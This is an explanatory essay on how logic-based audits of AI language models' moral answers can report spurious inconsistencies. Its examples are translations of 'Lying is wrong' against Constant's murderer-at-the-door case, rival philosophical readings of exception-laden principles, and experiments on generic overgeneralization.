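# Moral rules with exceptions and false findings of inconsistency in audits of AI systems

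## What does a moral consistency audit check, and what is a spurious finding?

A moral consistency audit collects an AI system's moral answers and checks whether they fit together. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that write text in reply to a user. People now ask them moral questions, such as whether to tell a dying parent a comforting lie or how to split a budget between two groups that both need it. Auditors can seldom mark the answers right or wrong, because thoughtful people disagree about them. Consistency looks easier to measure, because an auditor who takes no side on whether lying is ever acceptable can still object when a system both condemns and permits the same lie.

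Some auditors use formal logic to look for these clashes. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) explain that a reader may sense that two answers conflict but find it hard to say exactly where, whereas a logical proof can show the exact conflict. To construct the proof, however, auditors must translate the system's English answers into formulas. If a formula makes a stronger claim than the sentence it translates, the proof can produce a contradiction that isn't in the original answers.

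### The four steps of a logic-based audit

The auditor first asks the AI system about general principles ("Is lying wrong?") and about particular cases ("Was it wrong to lie to this man?").

The next step, formalization, translates each answer into a formula that a logical checker can process. Either people or a language model can do this. Nokhiz and colleagues used both human annotators and agents built on the Gemini model.

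The auditor then adds background premises, because answers in ordinary language rarely contradict each other word for word. Suppose a system condemns theft and approves of taking a neighbour's bicycle without asking. It has contradicted itself only if taking the bicycle was theft, and the answers might not mention that, so the auditor has to add it as a premise. Other background premises describe the facts of the case or are laws of the logic the auditor has chosen.

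Finally the checker searches for a contradiction: some sentence that it can derive from the whole collection along with that sentence's negation.

A moral consistency audit checks whether a set of statements is jointly consistent, meaning that they can all be true at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* gives two precise definitions of this property. A set is *consistent* if nobody can derive both a sentence and its negation from it. It is *satisfiable* if some interpretation, roughly a complete description of a possible situation, makes every member true. In the standard logic of "every", "some", "not" and "if", the same sets meet both definitions. An auditor can therefore prove a set inconsistent by deriving a contradiction from it, and prove it consistent by describing one situation in which every statement is true.

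Joint consistency requires that all the statements can be true together, not just each pair. For example, any two of the statements "Every lie is wrong", "What Ana told the attacker was a lie" and "What Ana told the attacker was not wrong" can be true together, but all three cannot. Joint consistency is also a modest virtue, since a system that praised cruelty in every answer could have it.

### A contradiction, line by line

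Three answers will serve as the running example.

- **A1.** Lying is wrong.
- **A2.** You should protect people from serious harm.
- **A3.** It is not wrong to lie to an attacker about where his victim is hiding.

Many people hold all three and see no conflict. In 1797, the French writer Benjamin Constant used the case in A3 against a "German philosopher" who, he reported, thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in our house. Immanuel Kant took the remark to be about him and replied.

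Suppose an auditor translates A1 as "for every x, if x is a lie, x is wrong". Let $L(x)$ mean "x is a lie", $W(x)$ mean "x is wrong" and $H(x)$ mean "x is a lie told to an attacker about where his victim is hiding". Let $c$ be the lie of this last kind that Ana told.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow W(x))$ | A1, as the auditor translates it |
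| 2 | $\forall x\,(H(x) \rightarrow \neg W(x))$ | A3, as the auditor translates it |
| 3 | $H(c)$ | background premise: the facts of Ana's case |
| 4 | $L(c)$ | background premise: a lie to an attacker is a lie |
| 5 | $L(c) \rightarrow W(c)$ | line 1, applied to $c$ |
| 6 | $W(c)$ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $H(c) \rightarrow \neg W(c)$ | line 2, applied to $c$ |
| 8 | $\neg W(c)$ | lines 3 and 7 |
| 9 | contradiction | lines 6 and 8 |

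The derivation uses only two rules. Universal elimination applies a statement about everything to one thing (lines 5 and 7). Modus ponens derives "q" from "if p then q" and "p" (lines 6 and 8). Both rules preserve truth, so any fault must be in the first four lines.

The speaker said neither line 3 nor line 4, but adding them is harmless, because line 3 describes the case under discussion and line 4 is true by the meaning of the words. Line 3 is still needed for the contradiction, since lines 1 and 2 could both be true if nobody ever lied to an attacker. Line 2 may be a little stronger than A3, since the speaker might make an exception for a lie that sends the attacker to another victim. This doesn't affect the result, because the auditor could drop line 2, ask about Ana's lie directly, and get line 8 as an answer.

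That leaves line 1. The speaker said "Lying is wrong", without "every". The auditor added the "every", and line 5 applies it to Ana's lie: "if Ana's lie is a lie, it is wrong". The speaker never asserted this and had in effect denied it in A3.

Without line 1 there is no contradiction, which can be proved with a world that contains only two lies. Ana's lie to the attacker is not wrong, and a car dealer's lie about a set of brakes is wrong. In this world, lines 2, 3 and 4 are true and line 1 is false. Whether A1 is true depends on what "Lying is wrong" means, and the derivation assumed a meaning without arguing for it.

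Some speakers do mean line 1. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, his 1797 reply to Constant, Kant calls truthfulness an unconditional duty and says that a man who asks permission to consider possible exceptions before speaking is already a potential liar. *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025) states the thesis as Kant's readers know it, that lying is always wrong, whatever follows from telling the truth. Line 1 is therefore a faithful translation of Kant's view, and he stays consistent by rejecting A3, which contradicts it. Constant narrowed the principle so that we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it. A3 does not contradict that version if the attacker has no such right. The same three English words can therefore belong to a contradictory set or a consistent one, depending on who is speaking.

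### Why later explanations cannot repair the result

Suppose the system, when asked to say more, adds that a lie which saves a life is of course a different matter. A human listener would take this as a clarification of A1, but a classical checker cannot, because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If $\Sigma \vdash \varphi$ (the sentence $\varphi$ follows from the premises $\Sigma$), then $\Sigma \cup \Sigma' \vdash \varphi$ for any further premises $\Sigma'$. The checker adds the clarification as another formula, lines 1 to 9 remain unchanged, and the new formula may well itself clash with line 1.

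Everyday reasoning often works differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the stock example of Tweety. We hear that Tweety is a bird and infer that Tweety flies, then hear that Tweety is a penguin and take the inference back. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because more information can defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* connects it with rough-and-ready generalizations that permit exceptions, and A1 looks very much like one.

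Because classical logic is monotonic, new formulas can create a contradiction but never remove one, so a longer interview can only make a clean result less likely, even if the speaker uses the extra time to explain. In classical logic, anything also follows from a contradiction, a principle called explosion. Once line 1 is combined with A3 and Ana's case, the checker can derive both that kindness is wrong and that it isn't. A finding of inconsistency alone therefore doesn't identify the premises that produced it. The auditor has to examine the derivation, which is always finite, and trace each premise to something the system said or something the auditor added.

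### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Many audits use a richer notation than the predicate "wrong". Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, has an operator $O$ for "it is obligatory that", and the other two common operators follow from it. In the scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls traditional, they are

- permitted: $P\,q$ means $\neg O \neg q$ (not-$q$ is not obligatory);
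- forbidden: $F\,q$ means $O \neg q$ (not-$q$ is obligatory).

So $P\,q$ is the negation of $F\,q$. Let $q$ be "you lie to the attacker". An auditor who treats "wrong" as "forbidden" and applies A1 to this case writes $F\,q$. A3 becomes $P\,q$, which contradicts it. The shorter notation makes the earlier mistake harder to see, because the auditor moved from lying in general to this particular lie before writing anything down.

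The operators also bring A2 into play. Let $p$ be "you protect the victim".

1. $O\,p$, from A2.
2. $O \neg q$, from A1 (this is $F\,q$ written out).
3. $O(p \rightarrow q)$, a background premise: however things go, provided they go acceptably, you protect the victim only if you lie.
4. $O\,q$, from 1 and 3.
5. $\neg(O\,q \wedge O \neg q)$, a law of the logic: obligations cannot conflict.

Lines 2 and 4 together contradict line 5. The derivation doesn't use A3, so the checker would report the same inconsistency for someone who had never thought about attackers. A reader would more naturally take A3 as the speaker's way of resolving the conflict between A1 and A2, but in a monotonic logic, adding A3 can't remove a contradiction that already follows from the other premises.

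Lines 3 and 5 come entirely from the auditor. Line 5 holds in standard deontic logic, the most studied system of its kind, but philosophers dispute it. Line 3 is a factual claim that may be false, because the victim might be just as safe if you say nothing. Kant saw this and limited his question to cases where a person cannot avoid answering yes or no. Even then, he doubted that lying was the only way to protect the victim, because the neighbours might seize the murderer while he searches the house after a truthful answer.

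### What makes a finding spurious

A finding of inconsistency is spurious when the contradiction comes from the audit's translation or added premises rather than from what the system said. The nine-line derivation mistranslates A1 if the speaker meant it to allow exceptions. The deontic derivation would produce a spurious finding if the victim could have stayed safe without a lie, even with both principles translated perfectly.

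A finding is spurious if the contradiction depends on a premise that the system neither stated nor is committed to by what it said, and the remaining premises are jointly consistent. An added premise doesn't always make a finding spurious. Line 4 of the table was also added, but no competent speaker would dispute it. If the system would stand by "every lie is wrong" when asked, the finding is real, even if the auditor reached it hastily.

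Calling a finding spurious does not mean that the system is consistent, since it may contradict itself elsewhere. If the system had called Ana's lie wrong in one answer and not wrong in another, with the same facts and the same sense of "wrong", the auditor could show the contradiction without relying on a generalization or a disputable premise.

### Four things called moral consistency

Researchers use "moral consistency" for several different properties. In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six and argue that a system can sometimes have good reason to be inconsistent in each. Their argument concerns real inconsistencies, whereas a spurious finding reports one that doesn't exist. Four properties are enough to show where it matters how generalizations are read.

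*SaGE* (2024), an early benchmark for language models, measured whether a model gives the same answer to questions that are worded differently but mean the same thing. A question about a single case involves no generalization, but when the question is itself general, the auditor must check that the paraphrase keeps the same meaning. Someone who holds both A1 and A3 can answer yes to "Is lying wrong?" and no to "Is every lie wrong?", because for them these are different questions.

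An auditor can check whether a system's principle matches its verdict on a case. Of everything an auditor can measure, this depends most directly on how generalizations are read. The verdict on Ana's lie breaks the principle "Lying is wrong" only if the principle was meant to cover her lie.

In a check for joint logical consistency, how a general statement is read matters when the contradiction depends on that statement, as it does in both derivations above. Two directly opposed verdicts on the same act contradict each other under any reading of the general statement.

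*Orderly preferences.* A system that ranks option a above b, and b above c, should rank a above c. Rankings of particular options make no general claim that an auditor could misread. But an auditor can misread a ranking of values, because someone can sincerely say that honesty matters more than kindness and still tell a kind fib at a deathbed.

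## What does "Lying is wrong" say if some lies are not wrong?

Whether A1 ("Lying is wrong") contradicts A3 ("It is not wrong to lie to an attacker about where his victim is hiding") depends on what A1 means, and moral philosophers have given more than half a dozen answers. The auditor's formula for A1, $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow W(x))$, covers every lie, which a speaker may not have meant. If the predicate $W$ stands for an overall verdict (a judgement of what is right or wrong in a case after weighing every consideration), the speaker may not have meant that either. Most of the rival readings change either the "every" or the predicate.

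### Speakers who mean every lie

On the strictest reading, the formula is correct as it stands, and A1 means *every lie is wrong, whatever else may be true of it*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls such a principle absolute. In its example, an absolute principle against breaking promises implies that every act that breaks a promise is wrong overall, even if it has redeeming features.

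Kant held A1 in this sense, and A3 contradicts it whether or not Ana lied. The nine-line derivation needed her lie because the formula covers only the lies that people actually tell. Someone who holds A1 as a principle also means it to cover lies that nobody has told yet, so A1 implies that a lie to an attacker would be wrong, contrary to A3.

Sandis (2021) writes in *Was Jesus a Moral Particularist?* that when someone brings up lying to a Nazi officer, defenders of principles can either insist that lying is always wrong or add an "unless" clause. The absolutist view may be less plausible, since many people find it hard to believe that Ana did wrong, but it is still coherent. An auditor who assumed that everybody allows exceptions would miss a real contradiction if a speaker meant that every lie is wrong and also asserted A3.

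Absolute principles can conflict with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if one principle condemns all acts of type X and another declares all acts of type Y right, one of them must be given up once some act is of both types. So an absolutist about lying can't treat A2 ("You should protect people from serious harm") as equally absolute if a lie is ever the only protection available. He can hold a single absolute principle, or choose principles that never conflict. A code made up only of prohibitions comes close, since a person can usually obey all of them at once by doing nothing.

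### Writing the exceptions in

A less severe reading keeps the "every" and shortens its reach: *every lie is wrong, except lies of the following kinds*. With $E_1$ to $E_n$ for the excepted kinds, the formula becomes

$$\forall x\,\bigl[(L(x) \wedge \neg E_1(x) \wedge \dots \wedge \neg E_n(x)) \rightarrow W(x)\bigr].$$

Constant's principle, that we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, is a version of the rule with one added condition. *Particularism and Default Reasons* (Väyrynen 2004) describes this as the usual response of generalists, the philosophers who think that morality depends on principles, and cites Shafer-Landau, Sinnott-Armstrong, Raz and Hooker. They argue that if a stated reason fails in some case, the real reason is more complex and nobody has yet specified it in enough detail. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of the essay collection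 *Challenging Moral Particularism*, Hooker would write the conditions into the principle about promises, so that if you promised freely, and nobody deliberately misrepresented the facts to you, and so on, then you have a moral reason to keep your promise.

A3 now conflicts with A1 only if the list of exceptions leaves out lies that protect a victim from an attacker. In that case the conflict is as real as it was for the absolutist, because a universal rule with listed exceptions still applies strictly to everything not on the list.

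The "and so on" is a problem because hardly anyone who says "Lying is wrong" has a finished list in mind, and Sandis remarks that nobody knows how many clauses a principle can take before it becomes meaningless. Two generalists, McKeever and Ridge, argue that the full list must still be finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports their argument that a wise person can reliably judge new cases, which would be impossible unless those judgements depended on a limited number of considerations that become relevant or irrelevant in regular ways. Critics reply that this overrates how reliably even wise people judge cases quite unlike any they have met. Even if a complete list exists, the speaker hasn't supplied it, so an auditor who writes one is guessing.

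Richard Holton proposed a way for the rule to allow for exceptions without listing them all. On his proposal, A1 means *if an act is a lie and "that's it", the act is wrong*, where "that's it" means that no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. A3 is then compatible with A1 as long as A2, or some other principle, supersedes the ban on lying in the attacker's case. However, somebody still has to judge when one principle supersedes another.

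### Ross on what counts against an act

The British philosopher W. D. Ross applied the rule to every lie but gave "wrong" a weaker meaning. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he distinguished a prima facie duty from a duty proper. A prima facie duty is a moral consideration that settles what to do unless a weightier one opposes it. A duty proper is what the person ought to do, given everything about the situation.

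In Ross's terms, A1 means that being a lie always counts against an act. Let $C(x)$ mean "something counts against x". The formula is then $\forall x\,(L(x) \rightarrow C(x))$, and for Ana's lie it gives $C(c)$, which is compatible with A3's verdict, $\neg W(c)$. If the speaker agrees with Ross, the "every" that looked like the auditor's mistake in the nine-line derivation was correct, and the mistake was writing $W$ instead of $C$.

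The stronger claim that nothing counts against lying to an attacker would still contradict Ross's version of A1.

Pietroski (1993), in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, illustrates the distinction with an example. Morty has promised to meet a friend at the station by three. On the way he sees a badly injured child, and helping the child will make him late. He ought to keep his promise and he ought to help, so apparently he ought to do both. But people can't be obliged to do the impossible, and Morty can't do both. The puzzle arises from using "ought" in two senses. Morty has a prima facie duty to be on time and another to help the child, but only helping the child is his duty proper.

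The term "prima facie duty" is unfortunate, because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist at first sight. Ross apologised for it and insisted that he meant "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation". He compared prima facie duties to physical forces. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

### Other things being equal

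Pietroski suggests reading moral principles like scientific generalizations that hold other things being equal, so that A1 means *other things being equal, a lie is wrong*. One such generalization is that a ball at rest moves in the direction of any force that pushes it. It is false as a strict law, because a second force may push the ball somewhere else, but it holds other things being equal. Physicists and biologists don't throw out such generalizations merely because they have exceptions.

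"Other things being equal" is vague, and he gives a condition for when a statement of this kind is true. Each exception must have an explanation in terms of some independent factor. Applied to A1, the condition comes to this:

$$\forall x\,\bigl[L(x) \rightarrow \bigl(W(x) \vee \text{a factor other than } x\text{'s being a lie explains why } \neg W(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Pietroski describes the clause as a promissory note, meaning that anyone who asserts the principle is committed to each exception having an explanation, even if nobody has found it yet. When astronomers saw that Uranus did not move as Newtonian mechanics predicted, they suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Their suggestion was more than an excuse for the theory because it committed them to a planet in a particular place, and observers who looked there found Neptune.

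On this reading, A3 doesn't conflict with A1 as long as something explains why lying to the attacker isn't wrong. The obvious explanation is that the lie protects the victim. A speaker who gives this explanation takes on a commitment beyond A3, much as the astronomers did when they posited a planet. If protection is the whole explanation, it doesn't excuse the same lie when the attacker already knows where the victim is. The reading doesn't allow a lie to be an exception without a reason. Some philosophers suspect that such a flexible clause leaves the principle empty, but the extra commitments can at least be checked.

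### Outweighed or cancelled

Ross and Constant can both accept A3, but they would describe Ana's lie differently. Ross would say that her duty to tell the truth still counts against the lie, but that the victim's safety outweighs it. Constant would say that she had no such duty, because the attacker had no right to the truth.

An outweighed duty still has effects. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress will feel some compunction, though not shame, and must somehow make it up to the person they promised. Morty owes his friend at least an explanation. Pietroski finds something similar when a promise turns out to be impossible to keep. Manny promises to repair the school bus but can't, because he knows nothing about engines. Depending on the circumstances, he may owe an apology or even the cost of the repairs.

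When a duty is cancelled, no reason to follow it remains. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and betray them, and the game is no fun unless they lie freely. A player who lied well has nothing to apologise for afterwards. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen discusses this case alongside two others. One is a white lie that bolsters someone's confidence in their appearance. A person who approves of it may think that the lie is slightly bad but kindness matters more, or that there is nothing wrong with it at all. Väyrynen prefers the weaker claim in many such cases. The other is a lie to a government death squad agent who is hunting for one's activist daughter. Some people think there is no reason at all not to tell that lie.

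To explain the difference, Väyrynen asks why lying is ever a reason against an act, and calls the answer the *normative basis* of that reason. He considers two simple theories. The first is that lying counts against an act because it damages useful practices such as trusting each other's word. Lying in Diplomacy is then no reason against an act if it doesn't significantly affect trust outside the game. The second is that lying counts against an act because the listener is owed the truth. The Diplomacy players gave up their claim to the truth when they agreed to play, and the death squad agent never had one because of what he would do with the information. Each theory predicts its own exceptions without needing a list of them.

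A1 can then also be read as saying that *a lie gives a moral reason against an act, except where the basis of that reason is missing*. This reading combines two ideas that Knoks names in *Moral Principles*. A contributory principle, such as Ross's, identifies what counts for or against an act without settling what to do. A hedged principle has a built-in "unless" clause that marks where it doesn't apply. Väyrynen's principle is a hedged principle about reasons. A3 could hold either because protecting the victim outweighs the reason against lying or because the attacker's purpose removes that reason altogether.

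An auditor who ignores this distinction can easily find a contradiction where there is none. Suppose a system asserts A3 and adds that there is still something regrettable, even a bit wrong, about deceiving anyone. If the auditor's only moral predicate is $W$, the added remark becomes $W(c)$, which contradicts $\neg W(c)$. But a speaker who thinks the duty not to deceive is outweighed can consistently say both things.

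### Doing without the principle

Cancelled duties are awkward for Ross, because if nothing counts against a lie in a game of Diplomacy, then lying does not always count against an act. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks that this can happen to any consideration. The same consideration may be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another, depending on the rest of the situation. Philosophers call this claim the holism of reasons.

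The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example about color to support the view that a reason for something in one case can be a reason against it in another. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you also believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue, not a weak reason to believe it is red that stronger evidence outweighs. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

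The boldest particularists conclude that there are no defensible moral principles. More cautious ones allow that there may be some, but deny that sound moral judgement depends on having them. Either way, they need to explain what purpose "Lying is wrong" serves. Dancy has suggested, writing about "Pain is bad", that such statements are reminders. On this reading, A1 means *lying has often been wrong, and may well be wrong again*. This doesn't conflict with A3, because it doesn't imply anything about the attacker's case.

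Particularists also take "That is stealing, and therefore you should not do it" to mean only that the act is stealing and is wrong for that reason, although it looks like a shortened argument with the missing premise "Stealing is always wrong". Similarly, when a system explains a verdict by saying that the act was a lie, an auditor who adds "Every lie is wrong" may be adding a premise that the explanation did not need.

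Holism doesn't prove particularism, because there could still be a principle that specifies when a consideration counts. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant arguably held that the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Hooker adds that people who judged everything case by case would be hard to predict and so hard to trust. These are good reasons to doubt particularism, but they don't show that a particularist who asserts A1 and A3 is contradicting himself.

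### Privileged conditions

Another reading of "Lying is wrong" came from a different worry about holism. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge quote Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who object that unqualified holism makes lying no more closely connected to wrongness than telling the truth. On that view, either can count for an act, against it or not at all, depending on the context. Yet someone who thought lying and truth-telling were alike in this way would seem to have missed something about lying.

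Lance and Little (2004), in *Defeasibility and the Normative Grasp of Context* and later essays, look for the missing connection in generalizations that can have exceptions. They read A1 as *in privileged conditions, lying is wrong*. Their model is the struck match, which lights under standard conditions but can fail to light in far too many ways for anyone to list. A person who understands matches knows that wet ones won't light and doesn't bother striking them. Understanding the generalization includes knowing how conditions can depart from the standard ones and what difference each departure makes.

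A3 doesn't conflict with this as long as the attacker's case falls outside the privileged conditions, as Lance and Little say it does. They say the same of Diplomacy, where no rival principle has to defeat the ban on lying because the ban has lost its point. Their account is broader than Holton's, because his "that's it" clause covers only principles that other principles supersede.

"Privileged" can't just mean "most common". Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, illustrates this with the example of fish eggs, which turn into fish, other things being equal, even if most of them never do. He then asks what makes conditions privileged. If they are the conditions in which lying is wrong, the generalization is trivial. If people choose them in some other way, they could have chosen differently. Someone could call damp conditions privileged for matches, regard a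 match that lights in dry air as the odd case, and still strike matches only where they light. Similarly, someone could call the conditions in which lying is right privileged.

Players of the game Diplomacy consent to being lied to. Lance and Little observe that this consent would be hard to understand if lying were not normally wrong, since there would be nothing to consent to. But people can understand ordinary honesty without knowing about games of bluff. This asymmetry is a reason, though not a proof, for treating ordinary conversation as the standard case. It helps less with white lies, where nobody has agreed to be lied to.

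### Generics, and why counting lies doesn't settle the matter

Many of Lance and Little's most effective examples are what linguists call generics, sentences such as "Tigers have stripes" that generalize without a quantifier like "all" or "most". Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are generics too. On his view, A1 means *lies are wrong, in the way that tigers are striped*, and any paraphrase that adds a quantifier changes the meaning. A permissible lie doesn't make A1 false, just as a tiger born without stripes doesn't make "Tigers have stripes" false, so A1 doesn't conflict with A3.

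An auditor who translates A1 as "most lies are wrong" rather than "every lie is wrong" still gets it wrong, because a generic is not a statistical claim. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only fertile females, a minority of ducks, lay them. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true, although very few do. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, although most books are. A generic also can't be used to answer a question about numbers. If someone asks how many tigers have stripes, "tigers have stripes" is not an answer, although "nearly all of them" is.

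Väyrynen notes that "Lying is wrong" could likewise be true even if only a few lies happened to be wrong. In an occupied town, almost every lie might be told to the secret police to protect a neighbour. The townspeople could approve of nearly all of these lies and still teach their children that lying is wrong. Väyrynen adds that generics are not only about the existing members of a kind. "Birds fly" also covers birds that could realistically exist, so a count of today's birds can't settle whether it is true. For the same reason, an auditor who finds that a system approved sixty lies out of a hundred has not yet found a contradiction with A1.

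Generics also vary in how many exceptions they tolerate, and Thakral makes use of this. "Pleasure is good" may have far fewer exceptions than "Stealing is wrong", and a principle against torturing babies for fun may have none, like "In chess, bishops move diagonally". The same speaker may mean one principle strictly and another loosely in sentences of the same form, so you can't tell from the grammar whether a principle is strict.

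They also differ in what they make it reasonable to expect in a single case. "Birds fly" makes it reasonable to expect that Tweety, a bird, flies, but "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" doesn't make it reasonable to expect that the mosquito on your arm carries it. So an auditor who knows only that A1 is a generic can't tell whether it creates even a presumption against Ana's lie. Most people who say "Lying is wrong" probably do intend such a presumption, but that comes from their beliefs about lying, not from the form of the sentence.

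### The readings compared

If "Lying is wrong" is read as a verdict that allows unlisted exceptions, it is a defeasible generalization, meaning that it can be true even though it has exceptions. Most readings of this kind still rule something out, as the last column shows.

| Reading | What A1 means | Does A3 contradict it? | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict universal (Kant) | Every lie is wrong. | Yes | Any lie that is not wrong |
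| Listed exceptions (Constant, Hooker and others) | Every lie is wrong, except the kinds on the list. | Only if the list omits lies like Ana's | An unlisted lie that is not wrong |
| Superseding principles (Holton) | If an act is a lie and "that's it", it is wrong. | No, if another principle supersedes the ban | A lie that is not wrong though no principle supersedes the ban |
| Prima facie duty (Ross) | That an act is a lie always counts against it. | No | A lie with nothing at all against it |
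| "Other things equal" law (Pietroski) | Other things being equal, a lie is wrong. | No, if something explains the exception | A lie that is not wrong, with no explanation |
| Hedged principle (Väyrynen) | A lie gives a reason against an act, unless the basis of that reason is missing. | No | A lie that gives no reason against the act although the basis is present |
| Privileged conditions (Lance and Little) | In privileged conditions, lying is wrong. | No, if the attacker's case is outside them | A lie in privileged conditions that is not wrong |
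| Generic (Thakral) | Lies are wrong, in the way that tigers are striped. | No | No single case; only a denial of the generalization itself |
| Reminder (Dancy) | Lying has often been wrong and may be again. | No | No single case; only a denial that lying has often been wrong |

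## Do people and language models mistake such generalizations for universal ones?

People often say yes to an "all" sentence that they know to be false when the matching generic is true. Psychologists call this the generic overgeneralization effect. An auditor who can't tell how a speaker means A1 ("Lying is wrong") could ask "Is every lie wrong?", but a speaker who thinks that a few lies are fine might still say yes. The best evidence for the effect comes from sentences about animals, and it is less certain whether it extends to sentences about lying.

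### Curly-haired gorps and egg-laying ducks

Researchers first found the effect in young children. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a 2002 experiment by Hollander, Gelman and Star in which three-year-olds said yes to "Do all books have color pictures?" as often as to "Do books have color pictures?" The children knew the word "all", because they almost always answered correctly when the experimenters showed them some crayons and asked whether all of them were in a box.

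Perhaps the children couldn't think of a book without pictures. Leslie and Gelman (2012) tested this by keeping the exceptions in view. They showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of invented animals, such as eight otherwise identical "gorps", six with curly hair and two without. Participants first pointed to each gorp, to show they knew that all eight were gorps. Then they answered whether gorps have curly hair, whether all of these gorps do, and whether all gorps do. The four-year-olds said yes about "all of these" on 21% of trials, but yes about all gorps on 51%. Taken literally, it can't be right to say no about these gorps and yes about all gorps, because all gorps include the ones in the picture. The answers make sense if the children often heard "Do all gorps have curly hair?" as the generic question, whose answer can still be yes despite two exceptions.

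The adults in that experiment didn't make the mistake. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, tested a wider range of sentences on 56 adults online. Each sentence had a generic version, an "all" version and a "some" version, and nobody judged the same sentence twice. Every "all" sentence in the table is false.

| Type of sentence, with an example | Yes to the generic | Yes with "all" |
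|---|---|---|
| Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Lions have manes; ducks lay eggs | 85% | 51% |
| Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Pit bulls maul children | 77% | 14% |

People mostly accepted all four types of generic, but they accepted the corresponding "all" statements for only two of them. Leslie and colleagues think the difference is whether the property is *characteristic*, meaning that it results from the nature of the kind. A lion has a mane because of what lions are, even though only adult males have one, whereas being a car doesn't explain having a radio in that way.

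The participants might have meant something true, for example that all *species* of duck lay eggs, or that all *female* ducks do. To discourage these readings, the experimenters told a new group how many of each animal there were ("there are 431 million ducks in the world"). Acceptance of the duck and lion sentences fell from 51% to 30%. In another experiment, people paraphrased the sentences, and fewer than 2% of the paraphrases mentioned species or a restricted group. Ignorance doesn't explain the effect either. When participants judged the "all" sentences before taking a quiz with items such as "Male ducks lay eggs", on 40% of trials they accepted the universal but showed in the quiz that they knew better. When the quiz came first, this still happened on 19% of trials.

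So the 51% probably overstates how often people make the mistake, and between a fifth and a third is a safer estimate for sentences like "All ducks lay eggs". Even that estimate assumes that "all" in ordinary English is as strict as the logician's $\forall$. If people use the word more loosely, some of these participants made no mistake. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, lists overgeneralization among several influential claims about generics that look more complicated after recent studies. The dispute matters less to an auditor than to a psychologist, because a speaker who said yes, whether by mistake or by using "all" loosely, was not committing to a strict universal.

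Lerner and Leslie propose that people judge an "all" sentence in two steps. They first consider the corresponding generic, and if it is true they feel inclined to say yes. Then, if they have time, they search for a counterexample. Consistent with this, participants in a study by Meyer, Gelman and Stilwell accepted "All dogs have four legs" more often when they had to hurry. The proposal also explains a finding by Jönsson and Hampton that people accept "All lambs are friendly" more readily than "All dirty German lambs are friendly". The second sentence follows from the first if both are universal, but not if both are treated as generics. Similarly, an auditor could easily meet someone who agrees that all lies are wrong and then denies that all lies told to protect someone from an attacker are wrong.

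People also make the opposite mistake and read a generic as close to universal. When Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman told participants that 30% of lorches, an invented animal, had dangerous feathers, many accepted the sentence "Lorches have dangerous feathers". Participants who heard only the generic mostly guessed that 100% of lorches had them. A listener can therefore take a generic to mean much more than a speaker needs to believe to assert it. An auditor who reads "Lying is wrong" and writes down "every lie is wrong" is making the same kind of inference.

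### Does the effect extend to morality?

Lerner and Leslie use the effect to argue against a common way of settling moral conflicts. When a principle clashes with a verdict on a case, some philosophers keep the principle because it seems so clearly right. Lerner and Leslie call this policy generalism, though generalists in the earlier, broader sense, such as Hooker, needn't follow it.

1. People often accept a false universal because the matching generic is true.
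2. They do so when the property is characteristic of the kind.
3. Moral properties are characteristic of kinds of act. Being wrong, for instance, seems to result from what lying is.
4. So people will often find "Lying is always wrong" plausible merely because "Lying is wrong" is true.
5. Nobody is justified in a belief if they have good reason to think that an unreliable process produced it, and no independent grounds for it.
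6. So the plausibility of a universal moral principle is not, by itself, a reason to keep it against a verdict on a case.

The experiments on ducks and tigers support premises 1 and 2 directly. For premise 3, Lerner and Leslie borrow test sentences that the psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues developed to distinguish characteristic properties from accidental ones. "Lions, by virtue of being lions, have manes" sounds better than "Cars, by virtue of being cars, have radios". Similarly, "Acts of lying, by virtue of being acts of lying, are wrong" sounds better than the parallel sentence about grading papers being boring. Here the two philosophers rely on their own judgement of a handful of examples, and they acknowledge that a full investigation would mean running the experiments on moral sentences.

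They add two pieces of indirect evidence. Children learn moral rules from very few instances, as people do with characteristic properties. And Van Bavel and colleagues (2012) asked people to judge acts such as carrying a concealed knife, either morally or by how practical or pleasant they would be. People then said whether everyone should be forbidden or required to do these acts without exception. The moral judgements predicted the universal ones better, and people who had judged morally were faster. But people may move quickly from "it would be bad of me" to "nobody may do it" because they think morality applies to everyone alike, not because they confuse a generic with a universal.

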